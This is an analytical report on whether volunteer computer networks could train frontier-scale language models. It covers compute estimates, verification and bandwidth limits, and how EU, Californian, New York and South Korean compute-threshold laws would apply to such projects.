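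The fingerprint proves that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A contributor could cheat by generating an answer with a small model and then running it once through the large one. Validators therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token. The system assigned the problems, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones, and it rejected answers that ended suspiciously early. The scores for the answers may have been a weak point, because contributors' machines calculated them and the only check that Jaghouar and colleagues mention is that the scores fell within set bounds.

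### Why gradients are harder to check

A DiLoCo round has no such shortcut. A validator would have to repeat the inner steps in order, which takes as much work as the original round, and the result might not match even if the volunteer was honest.

Different GPUs can get different results from the same calculation because they add numbers in different orders and round along the way. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so it gets 0 for 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 if it adds the 4 first, but 4 if it subtracts first. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an operation that comes out as 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. In training, each step starts from the rounded result of the last, so the differences can grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that two models trained on different types of GPU can end up with different weights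 even when the data, its order and the random seed are the same.

A mismatch could therefore mean either cheating or a different graphics card. To help distinguish them, the trainer can record extra information that lets an auditor remove the effects of the hardware. Covenant-72B's validator avoided this problem by testing an update's effect on the model instead of repeating the work.

Folding@home doesn't need to repeat runs because it computes a statistic over many trajectories, whereas a bad gradient alters the weights that every later training step starts from. The game projects are closer to Folding@home because a few bad games in a batch of thousands do limited harm, although a fault that affects everyone's software is more serious. KataGo asks volunteers to report odd-looking games, and in 2025 its developers urged people to upgrade after finding that the software could produce biased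 data.

### Experts that train separately

Groups could also avoid constant communication by each training a complete model on one subject, such as law or chemistry. They could then average the models' weights, or keep the models separate and add a router that sends each question to the most suitable one.

Averaging works only if the models are still similar. Two models might rely on the same two internal features but store them in opposite order. Each works well alone, but averaging them mixes the two features in each position. Starting every expert from the same pretrained model makes this less likely, but again requires someone to pretrain a model first. A router avoids the averaging problem, but then a chemistry question benefits only from the shared starting model and the chemistry group's work. Ten experts trained with 10^24 FLOP each use 10^25 FLOP in total, but they are not as capable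 as one model trained with 10^25.

Jaghouar and colleagues suggest merging models that have learned different kinds of reasoning. They think this could allow about ten times as much compute, but they call it an open question whether merging works for reasoning at all. Epoch AI describes two related systems, learning@home and SPES, that place the experts of a single mixture-of-experts model on different machines. Those experts have to work together during training, so they need much more communication than fully separate experts.

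### Returning only a score

Evolution strategies reduce a worker's reply to almost nothing. The coordinator sends each worker a random seed, a number from which any computer can generate the same long list of random changes. The worker adds those changes to the model's weights, tries the altered model on some problems and returns its average score. With θ for the weights, εᵢ for worker i's random list, N for the number of workers and Aᵢ for how far worker i's score is above the average, the usual update is:

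new θ = θ + α × (A₁ε₁ + A₂ε₂ + … + A_Nε_N) ÷ N

In the model with a single weight of 2, the right value is 3 and the score is minus the squared error. One worker tries 2.5 (ε = +1, scaled by 0.5) and scores −0.25. Another tries 1.5 (ε = −1) and scores −2.25. The average is −1.25, so the first worker is 1 above it and the second 1 below. The sum in brackets is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and dividing by the two workers gives 1. With α = 0.2, the weight moves from 2 to 2.2, closer to the right value, without anyone calculating a gradient.

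In *DART-ES* (2026), a recent version, workers change the weights in place, one layer at a time. This avoids storing a second copy of the model, so a worker needs only about as much memory as it takes to run the model. By the 2-byte rule, a 24 GB card could hold close to 12 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for ordinary training. *DART-ES* synchronises the new weights across all workers after each update, but in principle each worker could rebuild them from everyone's seeds and scores, which would mean sending a few bytes per worker instead of tens of gigabytes.

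*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with billions of parameters this way, even though one score gives very little information about so many weights. It reports better results than established reinforcement-learning methods on several measures, including stability. Both works start from an existing model, where a random change has a reasonable chance of helping. Neither is evidence that the method could pretrain a large language model, and neither tested it on volunteers' computers.

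### The part that stays in the cluster

INTELLECT-2 needed a powerful central trainer, which evolution strategies could in principle do without. By the 16-byte rule, its trainer needed about 512 GB of GPU memory, or at least seven 80 GB H100s, before counting activations. Training a model takes more memory than running it, and the difference in gigabytes grows with the model's size. Kryś and colleagues point out that a single Apple M3 Ultra with 512 GB of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Training all its parameters in the ordinary way would take nearly 11,000 GB.

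The trainer would also need a lot of computing in a bigger run. At INTELLECT-2's 4.5-to-1 ratio of generation to training, a reinforcement-learning run of 10^25 FLOP would leave 1.8×10^24 for the central cluster, which is 30 times INTELLECT-1's total. About 1,700 A100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that in 100 days. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to shift further towards generation as problems get harder, because a model must make more attempts for each useful answer. At 20 to 1, the cluster would need about 5×10^23 FLOP, roughly what it took to train Covenant-72B.

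## A worked estimate: a network of Folding@home's 2020 size set to train one model

Node0 had a little over 1,700 graphics cards, and Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Nobody has tried to train a model on a volunteer network that large, so what it could do has to be calculated:

operations performed = machines × peak speed × utilisation × share of time online × duration

The estimates below assume that everyone works on the same model, that the coordinator never has to restart the run, and that the software can use all the machines at once. The last assumption is very generous, because Agora admitted about 60 outside machines at a time and Covenant-72B merged at most 20 updates per round.

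### The network as it was in 2020

Epoch AI makes the simplest version of this estimate. It takes Folding@home's peak speed as 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s and runs the network for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

2.43×10^18 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

That is twice the lower legal threshold, and similar to the compute behind GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus.

Multiplying speed by time like this treats every machine as always online and always working at the quoted speed. The speed itself is the generous figure from the project's website. The three-day count by Zimmerman and colleagues lowers it to 1.01 exaFLOPS, and counting only GPUs, in native operations, lowers it again to 0.47. With 30% utilisation, the estimate becomes:

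280,000 × 1.672×10^12 × 0.3 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 1.2×10^24 FLOP

This is about a seventeenth of Epoch AI's figure and an eighth of the lower threshold. It is still 2.5 times what Covenant-72B used.

The 30% factor may lower the estimate too much. The figure of 1.672 teraFLOPS per GPU was deliberately cautious, and if it is closer to a sustained speed than a peak, multiplying by 30% deducts the same losses twice. Removing the factor gives 4×10^24. Keeping it but assuming every volunteer has a GTX 980, at 5 teraFLOPS, gives 3.6×10^24. Both estimates are below 10^25, even though they assume that nobody switches a computer off.

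### The same number of newer cards

Newer graphics cards have special circuits for the 16-bit matrix multiplications that make up most of training. Suppose each of the 280,000 volunteers has a card with a peak of 30 teraFLOPS for this work, roughly the level of an RTX 4060, and leaves it running half the time:

280,000 × 3×10^13 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 1.1×10^25 FLOP

That is just over the lower threshold, and a small change in any assumption would put it under. The 30% utilisation is probably too high for home computers. Avraham and colleagues report that Agora processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its GPUs could have performed. At 6 × 8.6 billion operations per token, about 22% of the available operations went into training, and its network had faster connections than most homes have. At 22% utilisation, the estimate falls to 8×10^24.

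| Network | Peak speed | Utilisation | Time online | FLOP in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's version of Folding@home in 2020 | 2.43 exaFLOPS | 100% | 100% | 2.1×10^25 |
| The 2020 GPUs at native speed | 0.47 exaFLOPS | 30% | 100% | 1.2×10^24 |
| 280,000 GTX 980s | 1.4 exaFLOPS | 30% | 100% | 3.6×10^24 |
| 280,000 cards at 30 teraFLOPS | 8.4 exaFLOPS | 30% | 50% | 1.1×10^25 |
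| The same cards at Agora's utilisation | 8.4 exaFLOPS | 22% | 50% | 8.0×10^24 |
| Folding@home in October 2025 | 0.0129 exaFLOPS | 30% | 100% | 3.3×10^22 |

The last row is about half of INTELLECT-1's total. To train anything near the threshold, a project would need volunteers as enthusiastic as those of spring 2020, with much better hardware.

### Why the run can't simply go on for longer

At 1.1×10^25 FLOP per 100 days, the network of newer cards would need about two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP. It could run that long, but the resulting model would be out of date, because algorithms and chips improve every year and a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier.

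Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training about 3 times as efficient each year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together, that makes a starting date one year later worth a factor of g = 3 × 1.35 ≈ 4. For a run that must end on a fixed date and lasts L years, the benefit is proportional to:

L × g^(−L)

The first term grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods and chips. The product is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln(g), which is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This agrees with Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90% range of 6 to 14 months. Under this model, a developer who waited 21 or 22 months and then trained for 8.6 months would finish on the same day as the two-and-a-half-year run, with about 3.5 times as much effective training.

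The limit on run length might be slightly higher for volunteers, because they can install new cards during the run. If only the algorithms go out of date, g is 3 and the best length is about 11 months. The network would perform 3.6×10^25 FLOP in that time. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 770,000 cards, nearly three times as many GPUs as Folding@home had at its peak.

### What home uploads allow

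The formula has no term for the internet connection, which can make the utilisation figure impossible to achieve. At the typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending an 8-bit change for every weight takes:

10 billion × 8 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 22 minutes

671 billion × 8 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 25 hours

With 25-hour uploads, the network could merge its replicas of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at most 96 times in 100 days, even if the cards kept training during uploads. The DeepSeek-V3 training run made about 235,000 updates.

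The network could merge updates to the 10-billion-parameter model about 6,500 times, but the model would need too much data. At 6 × 10 billion operations per token, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use 167 trillion tokens, 11 times the size of FineWeb. With a more usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation would train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. An 8-bit update for that model would take nearly 11 hours to upload. Covenant-72B's compression would reduce this to about 18 minutes, but each volunteer would need some 4,600 GB of memory to train the whole model.

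The coordinator would have to split the model over about 200 cards with 24 GB each. Each card would upload only its own part of the update, which takes about three minutes at 8 bits. Passing activations between cards throughout training is harder. Even with a much smaller model and activations compressed a hundredfold, Agora's machines could need 113 megabits per second for all their traffic at busy moments, nearly twice the typical home upload speed.

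Participants with better connections could train larger models. Epoch AI calculates that sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, would let INTELLECT-1's method handle a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so training compute would rise 64-fold. Sending data while the chips keep working could double the model size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these increases would raise INTELLECT-1's 6×10^22 FLOP to about 1.5×10^25. A network of well-connected servers with enough chips could therefore plausibly cross the lower threshold, but the calculation doesn't apply to gaming PCs on home broadband.

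### A threshold counts operations, not quality

A chip performs no operations while it waits for data, so the wait delays reaching the threshold but doesn't make it easier to avoid. When training is inefficient, though, every operation still adds to the total, even if it hardly improves the model.

Splitting training among many replicas makes it less efficient. If Epoch AI's rough estimate of a sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes is right, the network's 1.1×10^25 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained centrally with 1.8×10^24 FLOP. The volunteers' model would cross the EU's threshold even though a company could train an equally capable model while staying well below it. To match a central run of 10^25 FLOP, the volunteers would need 6×10^25 FLOP, which would take them about a year and a half.

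Discarded work widens the gap further. Covenant-72B's training run used only about 70% of the updates participants submitted, based on figures from Lidin and colleagues. If each discarded update took as much computing as an accepted one, participants performed about 1.4 times as many operations as the 6 × parameters × tokens formula gives.

A model can also be more capable than its training compute suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also get large gains from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A volunteer group that started from a good open model and improved it with these methods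 could produce a much more capable model than the 1.1×10^25 FLOP run would, using far less compute of its own.

### How far this is from the frontier

Epoch AI puts the useful training speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3×10^20 FLOP/s, assuming 30% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the site would take about ten hours to do the work that the newer cards would do in 100 days.

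Another of Epoch AI's examples is Anthropic's New Carlisle site, which has computing power equal to that of about 300,000 H100s. An H100's peak speed for 16-bit training is about 990 teraFLOPS, equal to that of 33 of the cards in the estimate. Matching the site's raw speed would take about 20 million home computers running half the time.

Much smaller clusters also outperform the 2020 network. Marin, an open-source AI project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026, 23 billion of them active for each token. 虎嗅's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) puts the planned training compute at 2.7×10^24 FLOP, over about three months on 11 racks of Nvidia GB200 chips. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so the 792 GPUs would do more than twice the work of Folding@home's 280,000 at native speed.

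Most developers keep the compute of their largest runs secret, but Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that many took considerably less.

Anthropic's disclosure puts frontier training closer to a volunteer network's reach than most outsiders had thought. The 3.6×10^25 FLOP that the newer cards could perform in 11 months might exceed the total for some Claude models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a dangerous model might need less compute than the agreements' designers assumed. backslashN adds that Anthropic's figure already includes the training after pretraining, so that stage doesn't add to the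 total.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3×10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since then could cut this to about 10^26. Even if these outsider's guesses are right, the newer cards would need two and a half years for the lower total, not counting any efficiency lost by splitting the work. Anthropic also hasn't published those methods.

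Reinforcement learning may suit volunteers better, since it is the part of training they can divide most easily. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pretraining result. The evaluation settings varied, so small differences may mean little. Volunteers would still need a strong pretrained model to start from and a cluster to do the training.

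### Growth, and how long it could last

Epoch AI finds that the compute used by the largest decentralised training projects has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade.

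The latest large runs suggest that growth in decentralised training compute has already slowed. INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024, used 6×10^22 FLOP, and Covenant-72B, whose results appeared in March 2026, used 4.8×10^23. That eightfold increase in 16 months works out to a little under five times a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but early growth was also unusually easy because the first projects were tiny.

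The speed of the largest network isn't clear. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the speed of Templar, which trained Covenant-72B, at 9×10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply an average of only about 7×10^16 FLOP/s. The higher figure may be the machines' peak speed, or it may include machines whose updates went unused. Using the lower figure, the data centre is more than 4,000 times faster.

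Epoch AI compares these networks with Folding@home and Bitcoin to judge how much they could still grow. Bitcoin miners compute about 943 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10^18 hashes, the guesses miners make to earn coins). One mining company reported that equipment and buildings cost about $30 million per exahash per second. At that price, the whole network would cost almost $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that that much would pay for an AI site using about a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a training run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

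From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough for another three to six years of rapid growth. The factor of 30 depends on the generous estimate of Folding@home's speed. It would be about 2 with the 2020 GPUs at native speed and 30% utilisation, and about 15 with the newer cards.

Bitcoin's machines can't train models, because their chips do only one kind of calculation. The comparison shows that people all over the world will buy expensive hardware for a shared network if it pays them, but it is much weaker evidence about volunteers. Epoch AI also counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide, many of which may often be idle. These are data-centre chips, mostly owned by companies that would want something in return.

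### Why people would join

Zimmerman and colleagues attribute the 2020 surge partly to people wanting to do something when they felt helpless. Few AI projects could offer a reason that strong. Some people would help because they want powerful models to be open to everyone, and others for the technical challenge or a place in the rankings. Agora's public dashboard gave each contributor a score and a rank, much like Folding@home's points. Hundreds of people have joined AI projects for these reasons so far, but Folding@home needed hundreds of thousands.

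A network could pay its participants instead. The Covenant-72B project rewarded participants through the Bittensor blockchain, and its organisers designed the system so that there were usually a few more participants than it could use, which meant that anyone who left could be replaced quickly. Even so, participation fell below expectations partway through, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its planned number of tokens.

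Pluralis wants contributors to share in the model's value instead. Each machine in Agora holds only one part of the model, so an ordinary contributor can't take the whole model and use it elsewhere. In principle, the contributors could then charge for access and divide the income, which Avraham and colleagues present as a way to make open participation pay for itself. But this would work only if customers wanted the model, and a model that trails the frontier has to compete with good ones that anyone can download for free. People who joined to make AI open to everyone might also object to a model that nobody can download.

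Electricity makes both kinds of payment hard to justify. If a home computer draws 200 watts while training and runs half the time for 100 days, it uses 240 kilowatt-hours, which cost $36 at 15 cents each. For 280,000 computers, the total is about $10 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting enough data-centre chips to perform 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million at 2024 prices. A sponsor who covered only the volunteers' electricity would therefore pay more than it would cost to rent a cluster, and would probably get a worse model.

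Using volunteers makes financial sense for a coordinator only if the volunteers pay their own bills, and even then one large donor may be easier to find than 280,000 small ones. Marin, for example, is training a model on computing donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Lori Huang, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

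## Laws that count a model's training compute: the EU, California and New York

Suppose a small non-profit finds 280,000 volunteers with newer graphics cards and solves the technical problems. It trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, then posts the weights online for free download. The training compute is 6 × 3×10^11 × 6×10^12, or about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. This is just over the EU's threshold and about a ninth of the 10^26 FLOP that California, New York and South Korea use. A larger version, with just over 770,000 cards running for 11 months, would pass 10^26.

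None of the four laws exempts a training run because volunteers own the machines. But they differ in whom they hold responsible and in how much they require of an organisation with very little money.

### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and releases it under their own name. If the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models and poses systemic risk. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), this postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, among other changes. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, keeps the two-week deadline.

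The two-week notification period can start before training does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start the period when the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold, and tell providers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run. The non-profit chooses the number of parameters and tokens, so it would know whether the model will pass the threshold before the first volunteer joined.

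A project that plans to stay below the threshold still has to track its training compute. If the non-profit planned for 8×10^24 FLOP but trained for longer because more volunteers joined than it expected, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of realising that the total would pass 10^25 FLOP.

The notification can be short, but it has to give the estimate to two significant figures, here 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and explain the method. The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error and suggests two ways to calculate the figure. The first multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. A volunteer network would struggle with this because the cards vary and people switch them off unpredictably. The second is 6 × parameters × tokens, which requires no information about the machines. Every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so training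 with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones wouldn't lower the total.

The non-profit could also argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. It would have a good case, because splitting a run among so many machines would probably leave the model much weaker than its training compute suggests. The European Commission considers benchmark results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and compares the model with the best ones available at the time. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising to add safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a risky model, not as proof that it is safe.

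The threshold may change, since the Commission can adjust it without a new act of parliament. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update without getting a commitment. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the rule would no longer cover the smaller run.

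### What counts towards the total

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines then deal with particular cases, several of which matter to volunteer projects:

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining and the provider's own later training | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including data the provider discards | Yes |
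| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose weights the provider then merges | Yes |
| Training the larger model in distillation | No |
| Recalculating activations to save memory | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

Eleven groups of volunteers could each train an expert with 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold. Under the rule on merging, if a coordinator averaged the experts into one model, the total would be 1.1×10^25 FLOP and the coordinator would have to notify the Commission. The guidelines don't mention combining the experts with a router that keeps them separate, but the phrase "integrating pre-existing model weights" probably covers it.

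How to count compute is less clear for reinforcement learning. In a run like INTELLECT-2, volunteers do most of the computing by generating answers for a central cluster to train on. If the answers stay private, all of that compute counts, even for answers that the system throws away.

Publishing every answer looks like a weak basis for excluding the volunteers' share of the compute. A literal reading of the exclusion for public data would remove that whole share, but the European Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, and a project that generated the data itself could tell them apart. The general rule also favours counting that compute.

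The guidelines don't address whether to count the compute used for updates that volunteers submit and the coordinator rejects. At Covenant-72B's rejection rate, a run with 8×10^24 FLOP in accepted updates would have used 1.1×10^25 FLOP in total, so including rejected updates could determine whether the coordinator has to notify anyone.

When a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the provider needed them to make the selection. Covenant-72B's system also tested updates and chose among them. A coordinator could argue that the rejected updates never changed the model, but a cautious one would count the compute used to produce them.

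Volunteers could also start from someone else's open model. The European Commission then treats them as the provider of a new model only if their changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning almost certainly stayed below this limit.

For an open model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 10^25 FLOP, which would take the 280,000 cards about three months. A volunteer project could therefore improve a strong open model a good deal without having to notify the Commission. If the project passed the limit and the original model posed systemic risk, the project would take on the full set of duties for its own version.

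### The coordinator as provider

According to the European Commission, when a collaborative project has a model developed by many individuals or organisations and then releases it, the provider is "usually the coordinator", although the project as a whole might count instead. If one party develops a model on another's behalf, the provider is the party that releases it. The 280,000 volunteers whose computers do the work are in roughly the position of a party developing a model for someone else, so the provider's duty would fall on the non-profit, not on the volunteers.

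The Act would still apply if the non-profit moved outside Europe, because it covers any provider that makes a model available on the EU market. The non-profit would also have to appoint a representative in the EU before release. It could avoid the Act by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", but a download page open to the whole world doesn't do that. If it did exclude the EU, a company that then built the model into a product for Europeans would become the provider in its place.

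The non-profit's better argument is that it isn't running a business. The Act covers models that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity", and a group of enthusiasts that sells nothing and publishes one model could argue that this doesn't describe it. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, partly supports this, since it says that occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists shouldn't normally count as commercial. The Commission took a similar view when it set the much lower threshold for calling a model general-purpose. It left out models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

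But a commercial activity doesn't have to involve payment. The definition includes models supplied free of charge, and the guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. Under the Blue Guide, non-profits can also act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. The Act's special treatment of open-source models would also have little purpose if free models were outside its scope.

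This second reading seems stronger for a large general-purpose model that businesses are free to build on, especially if the non-profit keeps releasing new versions. It is weaker for a one-off research project. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

### What open weights change

Publishing the weights would save the non-profit very little work. To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider has to license the model so that people can use, change and share it freely, give access without charge, and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The European Commission then excuses the provider from keeping technical documentation for regulators, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. The provider still has to have a copyright policy and publish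 a summary of its training data.

All of this is for models below 10^25 FLOP. Once a model poses systemic risk, the exemption disappears, however open the model is.

The exemption is more relevant to existing projects. The European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B, at 4.8×10^23 FLOP, is above that threshold, while INTELLECT-1 and Agora are below it. Pluralis plans to prevent users from downloading its models and to charge for access, which would disqualify any larger successor to Agora from the exemption.

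A provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce its risks for as long as it exists, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The non-profit would probably find these duties much harder to meet than the notification requirement.

Hardware is particularly hard to secure when it is in 280,000 homes. Theft of the weights might matter less, because the non-profit plans to give them away, but someone could still tamper with the model during training.

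The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce its risks and impose fines. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that in extreme cases, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would do little once thousands of people had downloaded the weights, because the Commission could make the non-profit take down its own copy but couldn't delete the others. Early notification therefore matters more for an open model than for one that a company keeps on its own servers.

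The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a non-profit with a yearly income of $1 million could in theory be fined many times its income. When setting the amount, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and whether the fine is proportionate.

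### California's revenue test

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The smaller volunteer run is far below that threshold, so the non-profit would have no obligations under the law.

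SB 53 would cover the larger run. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. The non-profit fits this definition well because it started the run and directed the computing, even though it owned none of the machines. The definition doesn't depend on commercial activity, so the non-profit's best argument under EU law wouldn't help it in California.

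Most of SB 53's duties, however, apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The main duties are to publish a safety framework and update it annually, and to report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). A small non-profit would be exempt from these duties.

It would still have two significant duties:

- When it releases the model, it has to publish a short transparency report. This gives the release date, the model's languages, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way for people to contact the developer. An ordinary model card could include all of that.
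- It has to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Neither duty requires the non-profit to tell California about the run while it is training. A frontier developer of any size can go past 10^26 operations without notifying the state. SB 53 uses compute to decide who has to publish information and report accidents, whereas the EU's law requires compute reporting.

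The non-profit would also face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring these duties, because the Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general might find another law to use.

A revenue test suits companies, but in a volunteer network the coordinator's revenue says little about the size of the run.

A rich company couldn't avoid SB 53's revenue test simply by setting up a small non-profit to run the network, because the law adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by or under common control with another. But if an independent donor, such as a billionaire's foundation, paid for the servers without controlling the project, the donation wouldn't make the non-profit a large developer unless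 it pushed the non-profit's own revenue over $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes SB 53's protections for employees who report safety violations. Volunteers who lend their graphics cards aren't employees, so those who noticed something dangerous would probably have to rely on other laws.

### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act has become much more like SB 53 since the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with the legislature to replace this test with a revenue threshold of $500 million. The training-compute threshold is 10^26 operations, as in SB 53.

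The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The non-profit would avoid the duties on large developers for the same reason as in California.

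Federal law could override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law that would replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. Neither would affect the EU's rule, which is the only one the smaller run triggers.

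South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the Act's safety duties, and further conditions on how advanced a system is and how much it affects people. An operator whose system meets these criteria has to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties have no $500 million revenue test, but the law is aimed at people and organisations doing business in AI, so the non-profit could argue again that it isn't a business. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines.

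For the non-profit, the four laws compare like this:

| Law | Smaller run (1.1×10^25 FLOP) | Larger run (just over 10^26 FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Notify within two weeks; all the systemic-risk duties, if the release counts as commercial | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Transparency report and incident reports, but no fines under the Act |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nothing | Exempt from the duties on large developers |
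| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Nothing | Risk management and a report to the ministry, if the other conditions apply |

### A protocol with no company behind it

The legal question is easier when a non-profit runs the project, because regulators have an organization to contact. Suppose instead that there is no non-profit. Anonymous programmers publish the training software, participants vote on the model's size and training data, and a program on a blockchain assigns the work. When training ends, every participant can assemble the finished weights, and somebody posts them online.

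The strongest argument that nobody has a duty starts with the wording of the laws. Under EU law, a provider is someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name or trademark. The programmers wrote software but may not have trained or released a model, and each volunteer did only a tiny part of the training. The person who posted the weights may have done nothing else. The website that hosts the file isn't the provider either, because the European Commission assigns that role to whoever develops and uploads the model.

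California's definition has a similar gap. In the larger run, no individual would have used anything close to 10^26 FLOP. The average volunteer would contribute about 1.3×10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 could perform at peak speed in five days.

The opposing argument is that someone still proposed the design, prepared the data and started the program, and under SB 53, having "initiated the training" is enough to count as a developer. The European Commission allows for the collaborative project itself to be the provider, and the AI Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body" as well as people and companies. On this reading, a group doesn't escape the law merely by failing to register itself.

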